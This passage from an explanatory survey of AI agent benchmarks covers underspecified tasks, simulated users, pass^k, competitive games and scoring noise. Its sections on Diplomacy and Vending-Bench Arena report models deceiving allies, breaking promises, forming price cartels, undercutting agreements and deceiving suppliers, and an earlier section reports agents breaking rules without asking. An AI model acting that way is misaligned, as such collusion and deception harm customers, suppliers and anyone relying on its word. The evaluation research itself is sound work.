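|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
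| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents often fail to finish when the goal is unclear. When the constraints are unclear, they finish about as often as they do with clear ones, but they break the rules and seldom ask first. The zero in the last row is weak evidence about the agents, though, because they can hardly follow a rule nobody has told them. The harness also affects how often agents ask. In NullClaw, they asked in 26.6% of the runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses.

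The evidence is mixed on whether vague information is worse than none. *LHAW* reports that a phrase like "the file" can be especially harmful because the agent confidently picks a file, while a complete gap may prompt a question. In *AM-Bench*, however, agents had less success with missing information than with ambiguous information in every category. Its estimates still support *LHAW* on goals. Agents asked more often when the goal was missing, and *AM-Bench* estimates that with answers they would have done better than agents with an ambiguous goal.

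### τ-bench and the chance of succeeding every time

Customers seldom explain everything in their first message. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in simulated conversations with customers of an online shop (115 tasks) and an airline (50 tasks). GPT-4 plays the customer from a script the agent can't see. The agent has tools for reading and changing the company's database, along with its policy document.

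In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If only one of these is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money and wants to know how much each would save. At the end, a program checks that the database matches the only correct outcome and that the agent's messages contain the two amounts.

A company with many customers needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced *pass^k*, the chance that all *k* independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an evaluator runs each task *n* times and *c* of the runs succeed, the estimate is

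pass^*k* = average over tasks of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For a task with six successes in eight runs, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. The more common measure pass@*k* requires only one success in *k* attempts, and here pass@2 would be 27/28, or 96%.

GPT-4o, the best model at the time, succeeded in 61.2% of single attempts at the shop tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was just under 25%. Pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.612⁸) if every task had been equally hard for it, and 61.2% if it had always solved 61.2% of the tasks and never solved the others.

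So the tasks differed considerably in difficulty, but many were neither certain successes nor certain failures. A model that always solves 24% of the tasks and has a 49% chance on each of the others would produce almost exactly these results, although other mixtures would fit too. This is better for a shop than one would expect from the 2%, because the shop could give the agent only the kinds of request that the agent handles reliably, if the shop can identify them.

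Scores have since risen considerably. On 20 August 2026, AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* (2026), an index of published results, ranked Claude Opus 4.6 first with 91.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 second with 91.7%. Some of the listed scores may come from a revised version of the shop tasks. The shop test is close to saturation for single attempts, but a model with a 91.9% success rate could have a pass^8 (the chance of solving a task in all eight of eight attempts) anywhere from 51% to 91.9%.

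Measuring consistency can also change a ranking. Across the incomplete tasks in *AM-Bench*, agents in the Codex harness succeeded more often than those in NullClaw (22.2% compared with 19.9%), but those in NullClaw had a higher pass^3 (12.1% compared with 9.7%).

A benchmark can be contaminated even if its conversations unfold differently every time. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard reports on its page *TAU-bench Airline* that one harness included test tasks among the worked examples it gave the model. The leaderboard now uses only a different harness for this benchmark.

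### Users who act and users who review

Customers in τ-bench can only talk to the agent. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telephone company whose customers also have to operate their phones. The agent can look up an account or enable roaming, but only the customer can read the phone's status bar or turn off airplane mode. A program builds each task by combining small faults, each of which comes with functions that create it, repair it and check the repair. There are 2,285 possible combinations, and the standard test uses 114 of them.

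GPT-4.1 solved 74% of the shop tasks and 56% of the airline tasks, but only 34% of the telephone tasks. When the models controlled the customer's phone themselves and received a summary of the problem, GPT-4.1 scored 18 points higher and o4-mini scored 25 points higher. They could often find a repair that they failed to talk a customer through.

Simulated users can also review finished work. *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has 138 tasks in 32 scenarios, and each scenario takes an average of about 90 tool calls and a million tokens. In one scenario, the agent builds the board game Gomoku in five stages, adding to its own code each time. If the work scores below 60%, the simulated user tells the agent which criteria it failed and why, and the agent can try again. GPT-5.2 had the highest average score, 56.5%.

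This feedback can supply a requirement that the request left out. The paper summarises the first Gomoku task as a request for a centred board of 15 × 15 lines, but one criterion requires the board to be 640 pixels wide, give or take four. The agent made it 600 pixels wide. It could not have inferred the right width from that request, but could easily correct it once told. AgencyBench therefore tests how well agents use feedback much more than whether they ask the right questions beforehand.

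### Changes during the run

Even complete instructions can become out of date while the agent is working. *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026) describes Gaia2, a 2025 test that takes place on a simulated phone with email, messaging and calendar apps. Events occur while the agent works, and some tasks depend on timing. For instance, the manager might ask for a table for eight unless somebody cancels by noon, and a cancellation could arrive while the agent is comparing menus. Other Gaia2 tasks involve ambiguous requests or cooperation with other agents. The tasks are fairly short, averaging 22.5 turns according to AgencyBench's comparison of benchmarks.

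*VibeLifeBench* (2026), by Xiaohongshu's Dots Studio and Evolvent AI, covers much longer periods. Its 200 tasks concern everyday matters such as travel, renting and renovation, and the median task lasts 29 simulated days. Of the 7,453 scripted events, 1,483 happen without notice to the agent. For example, the airline's records may show that a flight is late, but the agent finds out only if it checks the booking again.

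The tasks also contain unstated requirements. One task involves a 20-day trip to Japan with the user's parents. The mother's passport expires too soon, the diabetic father has to carry his insulin on board with a doctor's letter, and a fraudulent email demands a fee for a faster visa. The user mentions none of this, so the agent has to find it in the background material and the inbox.

Programs score what the agent has done and written, using a median of 58 checks per task. Serious failures, such as leaking personal data or exceeding a fixed budget, lose the agent the most points. Claude Opus 5 scored highest of the seven models, with 32.5 out of 100, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored lowest, with 21.1.

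All seven models did worse as a task went on. Opus 5 passed 52.0% of the checks on individual stages in the first third of the timeline and 37.7% in the last third. Yet tasks that covered more days were no harder overall (the correlation between length and score was 0.02). *VibeLifeBench* attributes the difficulty mainly to keeping track of requirements from one stage to the next.

The low scores may also reflect how the checks work. Some require a lasting record in a specific form, and almost no agent passes those checks. The paper acknowledges that the models do write things down, but rarely in the required form. A human assistant who kept the plan in their head, or in different notes, would lose the same points. The paper compares the models only with one another, so it is hard to know what score a competent person would get.

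### Is a hidden answer a real gap?

In most of these tests, somebody has written down the correct outcome before the agent starts. Such a task arguably isn't truly underspecified, because a full specification exists and part of it has only been left out of the instructions. A real manager, by contrast, may not know whether they want a quiet restaurant until they see the options.

The objection fails when the missing detail is a fact. The number of dinner guests is the same whether or not the agent knows it, so booking a table for the wrong number is a mistake. The objection is stronger for preferences and open goals, which benchmark makers often remove on purpose. Yao and colleagues used trial conversations to revise each τ-bench script until they were certain that only one outcome was possible. *SWE-Clar* takes its tasks from real conversations with clients, but it keeps only the final requirements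 where clients changed their minds, and it leaves out design jobs that are hard to judge objectively. These choices make automatic scoring possible, but they exclude clients who would accept many different results or who discover what they want along the way.

A hidden answer can penalise good judgement. If the manager would be happy with any of a dozen restaurants but the program accepts only one, an agent that makes a sensible choice will probably fail, while one that asks the manager a needless question will pass. One remedy is to check only the requirements that matter, such as the date, the price and the number of seats. If nobody can list these in advance, a person has to judge the result, as in the single real-world tasks discussed later.

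### Do simulated users behave like people?

Simulated users make mistakes, including critical errors that prevent even a perfect agent from succeeding. Barres and colleagues had annotators read conversations from all three parts of their test. The annotators found errors by the simulated user in 47% of airline, 40% of shop and 16% of telephone conversations. Critical errors occurred in 13%, 12% and 6% respectively.

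These errors matter most for pass^k. If each conversation independently has a 12% chance of containing a critical error, a perfect agent's pass^8 is only 0.88⁸, or 36%. This figure is rough because the 12% comes from 50 conversations and errors probably cluster in certain tasks. Later simulators may be better. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a related test in which agents search company documents, annotators found critical errors in 4 of 194 conversations. At that rate, a perfect agent's pass^8 would be about 85%.

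The telephone customers make fewer errors because their tools limit what they can do. But an error rate measures only how well a simulator follows its script, and real customers may behave quite differently. *τ-Voice* (2026), a version with spoken conversations, acknowledges that its simulated customers are more patient than real ones and have perfect memory. Vijayvargiya and colleagues warn that their simulated user may be too cooperative. This simulated user could also name the files that needed changing, which many people who report a bug could not do.

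The human check in AgencyBench has a similar limitation. Experts rated the simulated user's feedback on 50 runs at 4.69 out of 5 for consistency with explanations that other experts had written. This is good evidence that the feedback is accurate, but the feedback is a list of failed criteria, and few real users would respond to a disappointing game that way.

Two studies test how closely simulated users resemble people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaced the simulator with people in 165 τ-bench tasks, kept the agent and scoring the same, and reported that the people behaved differently from simulated users. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), also using τ-bench, concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people. A τ-bench score therefore poorly predicts how often an agent would satisfy real customers. Comparisons between models are safer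 because all the models face the same simulator, but they could still mislead if one model handles confused or impatient people better than another.

Researchers can write more difficult customers into the scripts. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) has 580 tasks built around users' emotions, in settings that include a bank, a school and a telehealth service. Reviewers corrected 101 of them before release. Even a correct script only describes how its author expects an upset customer to behave.

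## Tests in which models compete

When two models compete in a game, the rules determine the winner, so the evaluator needs neither a script nor an expected outcome. Tests with simulated customers need both, because the customer follows the script and a program compares the agent's work with the expected outcome.

A test in which models compete also gets harder without anyone rewriting it. A trick that beats this year's models will fail once next year's models learn to counter it, so a player has to improve to keep its rank. The test has no fixed top score, because a better player can always beat the current best. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, the August 2025 post that launched Kaggle Game Arena, gives much the same reasons for testing models with games. Google adds that games have clear winners, unlike tests in which people choose the answer they prefer.

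A win against a strong opponent counts for more than a win against a weak one. A model that wins 60% of its games may be very good, or may have played mostly weak opponents. Evaluators therefore use a rating model to estimate each player's strength from the results.

### From wins to ratings

For games between two players, the usual choice is *Elo*, which comes from chess. If the players have ratings *a* and *b*, the first player's expected score is

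*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*) / 400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With a lead of 100 points, *E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%. That could mean 64 wins and 36 losses in 100 games, or 28 wins and 72 draws.

After each game, the player's rating changes by *K*(*S* − *E*), where *S* is the actual score and *K* sets the step size. With *K* = 20, a player who leads by 100 points gains 7.2 points for a win and loses 12.8 for a defeat. If the player does win 64% of the time, the gains and losses cancel out and the rating settles.

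The *Plackett–Luce* model handles games with several players. Each player has a positive strength, and their chance of winning is that strength divided by the sum of all the players' strengths. With strengths 4, 2 and 1, the first player wins with probability 4/7, or about 57%. The same rule then applies to second place, where the player with strength 2 has a 2/3 chance of beating the player with strength 1. The players therefore finish in order of strength with probability 4/7 × 2/3, or about 38%.

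With only two players, this model is Elo on a different scale. A player who is twice as strong as another leads by about 120 Elo points. Both models assume that a player's strength is the same against every opponent.

### Agent Island

*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) uses Plackett–Luce to rank models in a game inspired by the television contest *Survivor*. Seven randomly chosen models play under anonymous names. In each of five rounds, every player picks another for a private conversation, then tells the group why it should stay. The players vote secretly to eliminate someone, with ties settled by a random draw, and then update their memory of the game. When two players are left, both make a final speech and the five eliminated players choose the winner, so a player has to survive the votes without alienating the rivals who will later judge it.

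In the third round of one published game, a player called QSZX noticed that two rivals had used almost identical phrases and accused them of coordinating. Both rivals voted against QSZX, citing the accusation. A third player's vote completed the majority, and one of the accused players later won the game.

Murphy's results cover 999 games and 49 models. The ranking uses only the winner of each game. It is Bayesian, so every model starts with the same broad range of plausible strengths, averaging 1, and the results narrow each model's range. A win against strong players raises a model's estimated strength more than a win against weak ones.

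GPT-5.5 came first with an estimated strength of 5.64 (95% interval 3.73 to 7.97). It won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, compared with the one in seven expected if all players were equally matched. GPT-5.2 followed with 3.10 (2.07 to 4.57) and GPT-5.3 Codex with 2.86 (1.84 to 4.21). The estimated probability that GPT-5.5 is stronger than GPT-5.2 is 99.8%, and its expected win rate against GPT-5.2 is 64%, equivalent to a 100-point Elo lead. The probability that GPT-5.2 is stronger than GPT-5.3 Codex is only 66%.

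The rank alone can be misleading. GPT-5.4 Pro came 20th after losing its only game. Its interval runs from 0.02 to 3.35, so its position mostly reflects the starting assumption.

Murphy also looked for favouritism in final votes where the finalists came from different companies. Voters were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist from their own company than other voters were (95% interval 4.7 to 11.8). The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI models and 3.7 for Anthropic models, the latter too small to distinguish from zero. The names were anonymous, so models may have recognised a familiar style or been more convinced by arguments that resembled their own.

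OpenAI models took the first four places, so the favouritism may have distorted the ranking, but it probably explains only a small part of their lead. If two of the five voters come from OpenAI, an OpenAI finalist gains about a third of a vote on average, which matters only when the vote is close. The estimate doesn't cover favouritism in the earlier elimination votes.

### Kaggle Game Arena

Most games in Kaggle Game Arena depend less on the opponents' goodwill. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the three pilot games. In chess, both players see the whole position. In poker, each player's cards are hidden from the others. Werewolf is a group game in which a hidden minority tries to avoid being voted out, so it tests how well models persuade and detect lies.

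The platform opened with a chess knockout between eight models, but Google bases the rankings on a separate competition in which every pair of models plays over a hundred matches. A knockout is a poor measure of strength. If each match were a single game without draws, a model rated 100 Elo points above every rival would win each match 64% of the time, and all three rounds only 26% of the time. Over a hundred games against one of those rivals, it would almost certainly win more games than it lost.

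When Kaggle added poker and Werewolf to its tests in early 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top places in all the rankings, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*. Those standings predate Gemini 4 and the GPT-6 models, so they don't show which model plays best now. Google owns Kaggle and the winning models, but it has published the code for the games and the harnesses so that outsiders can check the tests.

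### Negotiation and betrayal

AI Diplomacy puts models in a board game where negotiation matters as much as tactics. Duffy launched it in June 2025 with 18 models. The technology publication Every explains the rules in *AI Diplomacy*. Seven European powers compete for 34 supply centres, and the first to own 18 centres wins. The players exchange messages, then secretly submit their orders, which all take effect at once.

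Promises matter in Diplomacy because most attacks need help. If one French army attacks one German army, each has a strength of 1 and the attack fails. If an Italian army supports the attack, France has a strength of 2 and wins. But France doesn't learn whether Italy kept its promise of support until the orders are revealed.

In one early game, OpenAI's o3 led a coalition against Germany, played by Gemini 2.5 Pro, while secretly protecting Germany from elimination. It then changed course and won. Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You* contrasts this with the Claude models, which kept cooperating even when survival required deception. Single games can't show how often a model deceives or cooperates.

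*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) turns the board game Diplomacy into a more controlled test. The model under test always plays France, against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. It plays 20 games, each ending by the game year 1925. The score rewards surviving, owning supply centres and winning early. Larger models generally did better, and the scores correlated at 0.65 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers.

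To measure honesty, the researchers had one copy of GPT-4o pick out France's promises and another judge whether France kept them in its next orders. They tested four models in eight games each. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51%. All four models broke most of their promises to support another power's units or join an attack (60% to 78%), but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay out of the way.

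Duffy and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models sense how much a promise would limit their strategy, because they kept the promises that restricted them least. A simpler explanation is that staying out of the way is easy, while supporting an ally takes a correctly written order. The game rejected 6% to 14% of orders in the main test, and the judges counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so some "betrayals" may have been mistakes. The judges were also imperfect, with only moderate agreement after allowing for chance in a check on 50 messages.

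A separate experiment tested deception directly. The researchers set up a position in which every other power saw Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey how to win them over. Lying improved another power's attitude in 11% of attempts, and a command from a fake administrator did so in 31%. Appeals to reason, empathy or fairness achieved very little. One small model, Mistral-Small, played all the other powers, so a stronger model might be harder to fool.

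Negotiation may also have held back o3, the best player. With messages allowed, o3 and Kimi K2 scored about the same (a difference of 0.65 points, p = 0.79), but without messages o3 led by 3.1 points (p = 0.02). The researchers suggest that good relations made o3 reluctant to take its allies' territory. Because the test rewards only conquest, a model that honours its alliances can lose points.

### Vending-Bench Arena

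Andon Labs also added competition to its vending machine simulation. In Vending-Bench Arena, the agents run machines at the same location for a simulated year and can email, trade with and pay one another. Each is scored on its own bank balance. Agents can all earn more at the customers' expense by agreeing to keep prices high, so the game is not zero-sum, unlike chess.

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 competed to sell drinks from vending machines. They knew that their competitors were AI agents but saw only human pseudonyms. They all paid $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to Reece's (2026) summary of TechCrunch's report. Sol earned one cent less per bottle than it would have at the agreed minimum, but its machine became the cheapest.

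The table compares balances from the Arena with those from solo runs. The July Arena figures come from the Japanese site TechFeed, and the rest from Andon Labs.

| Round | Model | Alone | In the Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 |
| July | Kimi K3 | – | about $3,200 |
| September | GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
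| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| September | Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |

(Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives $11,182 as Opus 5's balance in the competition, but that is its solo average.)

Every model tested both alone and in the Arena earned less in the Arena, as expected when machines compete for the same customers. Opus 5 earned more than GPT-5.6 Sol when each ran alone, but slightly less in competition. Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 also changed places, but they finished only $164 apart over four games, which is too little to rank them.

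The Arena's records are at least as informative as its ranking. Andon Labs found that Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. The three models in the September round did not collude, but all of them deceived suppliers. A solo run could not have shown the difference in collusion because it has no competitors.

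### What a rating depends on

A rating describes a player relative to the *pool*, the set of players it has been compared with. Doubling every strength in Agent Island would not change any of the predictions, so GPT-5.5's strength of 5.64 means only that it is about 1.8 times as strong as GPT-5.2. Murphy acknowledges this dependence on the pool, and Google regards it as an advantage because the test gets harder as the players improve.

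Evaluators can still compare generations of models by keeping old ones in the pool. Agent Island's ratings imply that GPT-5.3 Codex would beat a DeepSeek-R1 model from May 2025 in 92% of contests. But old models become less useful as opponents as the gap in skill widens. At a gap of 1,000 Elo points, the weaker player's expected score is 0.3%, so an evaluator might need hundreds of games to see it win once.

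Another solution, used by Duffy and colleagues, is to have every model play the same six opponents, so that a higher score means better play against them. However, this puts a ceiling back on the score. Even Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France with a more aggressive prompt, compared with three using the basic prompt. A much stronger model could soon win nearly every time, and the test would then measure only how quickly it won. Devstral-Small's improvement also shows how much a score can depend on the prompt.

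A single rating also fails when models tend to beat one another in a circle. Suppose A beats B in 70% of games, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. All three get the same Elo rating, which wrongly predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. In Google's system, every pair plays many matches, which gives enough results to detect such a circle. Agent Island rarely has the same group of players twice, and Murphy lists not accounting for particular match-ups as a limitation.

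Adding copies of a model makes this worse. If a developer enters a second version of C that plays exactly like the first, A has two opponents it usually loses to, and B has two it usually beats. If all pairs play equally often, B's average score rises from 50% to 57% and A's falls to 43%, although no model plays differently. Murphy never puts the same model in a game twice, but related models from one company can meet. Allowing only one model per company in each game would prevent a finalist from getting votes from related models, and evaluators could reduce the effect of copies by giving each family of models equal weight.

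Alliances can distort results even between unrelated models. In a seven-player game, two players who protect each other can eliminate a stronger third. Murphy treats such alliances as part of the skill under test, which is reasonable if they arise during the game. That reasoning would not apply if a developer trained its models to recognise one another and vote together, because their wins would then depend on how many of them were playing.

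### Training for a known game

Duffy and colleagues call Diplomacy resistant to memorisation, and Murphy makes a similar argument about adaptive opponents in Agent Island. As with other responsive tests, though, a developer can train a model on the game itself. Duffy and colleagues mention Cicero, a Meta system that reached human-level play at Diplomacy in 2022 after extensive training on human games. Chess is even more open to this kind of training because a model can practise against specialised programs such as Stockfish, which Google says would beat every leading language model.

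The designers disagree about whether training models towards a benchmark is a problem. Google keeps adding games so that practice on one does not help much with the next. Duffy, writing in Every, argues that developers' training towards benchmarks is a reason to choose benchmarks well. In Duffy's view, a negotiation benchmark is useful partly because it encourages developers to make their models better at negotiating.

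That is a good answer only if the skill carries over to negotiating with people. A model could instead learn only which phrases persuade other language models. Murphy has released the logs of all 999 games, including private messages and the reasons for votes. The logs are useful for research, but they are also good training material, and Murphy acknowledges that others could use them to make models more persuasive.

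### Whether competition prevents saturation

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues write that head-to-head play prevents saturation because the opponents improve along with the models. Murphy writes, more cautiously, that it is always possible for a new model to beat the current leader. But if progress in the game levels off, the best models would trade wins, and the test would be saturated just as a static benchmark can be.

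Smaller gaps also take many more games to detect. If one model wins 64% of its games against another, about 50 games are usually enough to tell the two apart. If it wins 52%, as Agent Island's ratings predict for GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.3 Codex, the evaluator needs about 2,400. A game with seven players and one winner requires even more games, because somebody else usually wins, and that result doesn't directly show which of the two played better. Murphy could get more information from each game by also rating players on the order in which they were eliminated.

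Competition between models removes the ceiling on scores, but it does not guarantee that the scores will usefully separate the models. It also does not show how much the models have improved. A chess ranking of language models has a leader whether the players are beginners or grandmasters, and only games against a fixed outside opponent, such as Stockfish at a set strength, would distinguish the two cases.

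When each model ran the vending machine simulation alone, GPT-6 Sol earned one and a half times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, a measurable improvement on the same task. Its Arena balance was also higher, $10,530 compared with about $7,400, but it faced different competitors, and none of them joined a cartel. To find out how much of that increase came from better play, Andon Labs would have to run GPT-6 Sol against the opponents GPT-5.6 Sol faced in July.

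## Noise, budgets and scoring rules

Two runs of the same agent can end very differently, so a fair comparison of GPT-6 Sol with GPT-5.6 Sol would also need enough games. For the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard, Andon Labs averages five runs per model. Suppose a model's five runs end with $2,000, $3,000, $4,000, $5,000 and $6,000. The average is $4,000, and the standard deviation, which measures how far single runs typically fall from the average, is about $1,581. The 95% confidence interval then extends

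2.776 × $1,581 / √5 ≈ $1,960

on either side of the average. (The 2.776 is a standard multiplier that allows for having only five runs.) The model's long-run average could plausibly be anywhere from $2,040 to $5,960.

If a second model's runs vary just as much, the two averages must differ by about $2,300 for the difference to be statistically significant. The true gap must be about $3,200 to have an 80% chance of being detected. If one model really earns $2,000 more than the other, the difference would be missed more often than not. Detecting a $1,000 gap would take about 40 runs of each model. At $810 per run, GPT-6 Astra's runs alone would cost over $32,000.

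### Where the noise comes from

Small differences between runs grow over a long task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two harnesses. A score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run chosen, so a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then followed different strategies. Scores varied even with the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, set to zero.

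Scores on a single task can vary far more. On one expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 and then 0.70, so a single run of each could have put either model far ahead. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that on its task, detecting a model upgrade takes about 21 runs of each version, and telling coding agents apart takes roughly 39 to 113.

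Machine resources also affect an agent's score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, between the setups with the most and the fewest resources.

Renewing a benchmark's tasks adds noise because scores depend on which tasks are drawn. If a model passes half of 100 randomly drawn tasks, the 95% interval is about 10 points either way. Two such models tested on different draws would have to differ by about 14 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the same level. If both are tested on the same tasks, an unusually hard draw lowers both scores, and comparing results task by task can detect smaller differences. Running each task several times averages out random variation between runs, but it doesn't reduce the error from which tasks were drawn.

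### Pass/fail, partial credit and open-ended scores

Suppose an agent has to speed up a database query that takes 16 seconds, and an expert can cut this to 4. With *pass/fail* scoring, the agent gets a point for reaching 4 seconds and nothing for 5. *Partial credit* rewards progress towards the expert's result but usually gives nothing extra for beating it. An *open-ended* score keeps rising if the agent gets the query down to 2 seconds or 1.

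*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) re-scored released runs from eight benchmarks to see how much these choices matter. It grouped agents into *tiers*, within which a benchmark cannot reliably tell agents apart.

Part of the problem is that a single pass or fail carries little information. The top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified were 3.6 points apart, and the test can detect only differences of about 6.3 points or more, so they formed one tier. The ten agents together solved 91% of the tasks, so their close scores were not due to a lack of unsolved tasks.

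Errors in the tests are larger than the score gaps between agents ranked next to each other. Stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions. Correcting the results reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had different scores, but so did deleting the same share of passes at random, so the order of close neighbours was mostly noise. The correction still helped separate agents into broader tiers, shrinking the top tier among the leading 30 from 23 agents to 5.

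Dong and colleagues also object that pass/fail scoring ignores how far a run exceeds the *reference*, the human or expert result that counts as a pass. On ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests without perfect solutions, almost half the runs beat the median human contestant. When the researchers used that contestant's result as the pass mark, five models passed 39 of the 40 problems and the top ten formed one tier. The original contest scores separated the same runs into three tiers.

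Raising the pass mark did not solve this, because a pass mark separates only models whose ability is close to it. With the contest winner as the reference, 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on every problem.

The table shows how many tiers the best models form under three scoring rules. SWE-fficiency and AlgoTune reward faster programs, and MLE-bench uses machine-learning competitions. Each comparison includes ten models, except SWE-fficiency, which has seven.

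| Benchmark | Runs above the reference | Pass/fail | Partial credit up to the reference | Credit above the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Giving credit for results better than the reference helped on ALE-Bench and AlgoTune, where pass/fail scoring no longer separated the leading agents. It didn't help on the other two benchmarks, where pass/fail scoring still did. On MLE-bench, it made the ranking slightly coarser because a few extreme results added noise.

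### A score based on ratios

For positive quantities such as running time, Dong and colleagues propose

*s* = *G* × min(3, max(0, log(*J* / *J*_base) / log(*J*_ref / *J*_base))).

*J* is the agent's result, *J*_base is a weak starting point, and *J*_ref is the reference. *G* is 1 if the work passes a strict validity check and 0 otherwise, so a fast query that returns wrong data scores zero.

In the example, *J*_base is 16 seconds and *J*_ref is 4. A query that takes 8 seconds scores 0.5, one that takes 4 scores 1, and one that takes 2 scores 1.5. Each halving of the time adds half a point, up to the limit of 3 at a quarter of a second.

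The logarithm follows from two requirements. The score should not depend on the unit, so seconds and minutes must give the same result, and two successive improvements should earn the sum of their separate credits. A linear score also lets a few tasks dominate. On ALE-Bench, the top 5% of tasks supplied 79% of the linear total, compared with 11% of the logarithmic total. The limit of 3 is a convention that keeps any one task from contributing too much. The score therefore still has a ceiling, though a much higher one.

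To see what pass/fail scoring leaves out, the researchers re-ran 13 Terminal-Bench tasks and recorded the quantity each task measures. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same number of passes. All their runs passed on a portfolio-optimisation task, but Opus typically achieved a 10.9-fold speedup, while the other two achieved 1.3-fold, about the same as the reference solution. Each model ran each task only three times, so the evidence for an overall ranking is weaker than the evidence for differences on single tasks like this one.

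The remedy applies only to tasks that compare a quantity with a threshold, which are a minority of agent tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 18 such tasks out of 89, and Dong and colleagues found none in samples from SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld-Verified and τ²-bench. Checking whether a customer's flight is on the right date, for example, involves no threshold.

### Credit for unfinished work

A long task without a natural quantity can still have intermediate goals. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, divide each of 46 command-line tasks into subtasks, such as repairing a data pipeline and reproducing a figure. A program gives subtask *k* a score *r*ₖ between 0 and 1, and the task's score is the weighted average

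*R* = (*w*₁*r*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*r*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₖ).

An agent that completes two of four equally weighted subtasks and half of a third scores 2.5 / 4, or 0.625. Most of the credit comes from hidden checks with harder inputs, so it is hard to score well by fixing only the visible examples.

Li and colleagues tested 17 models once on each task. Only 6.4% of the 782 runs reached 0.95, their threshold for success, and 30.8% scored below 0.05. The remaining 62.8% made partial progress that pass/fail scoring would have recorded as failure. Ten models never got a perfect score, so a test that counted only perfect scores could not have ranked them against each other. Kimi K2.6 never reached even 0.95, but it scored 0.94 on one task and averaged 0.25.

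Grok 4.5 did best, with 13 successes, an average score of 0.51 and perfect scores on 19.6% of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had seven successes each. Each model ran each task only once, and Grok's success rate of 28.3% has an interval of about 13 points either way, so its lead in successes is less certain than it looks.

Partial credit also depends on how the designers divide and weight a task. An agent that does 90% of a data repair may save an engineer a day of work, or leave a file that nobody can use. A good benchmark would report both the average score, which includes partial credit, and the success rate, which counts only completed tasks.

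The choice of passing cutoff can greatly change how capable agents appear. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of everyday digital work, 53.9% of runs pass at a cutoff of 75%, 31.7% at 85% and 7.4% at 95%, so a claim such as "agents complete a third of everyday tasks" means little without the cutoff. The ranking of agents changes much less, although it becomes less stable at 95%.

Time limits also affect scores. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, 79% of unsuccessful runs ended when the 90-minute limit expired with the agent still working, so the benchmark measures how much an agent can do in 90 minutes rather than whether it could eventually finish.

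### Scores as a function of tokens

*More compute, more capability*, published in 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that evaluators should report a curve showing how performance changes with the number of tokens the agent may use, instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score there is only a lower bound.

The institute compared budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens on its short cybersecurity tasks. The larger budget raised the leading models' time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The institute set this horizon at 80% success instead of METR's 50%.

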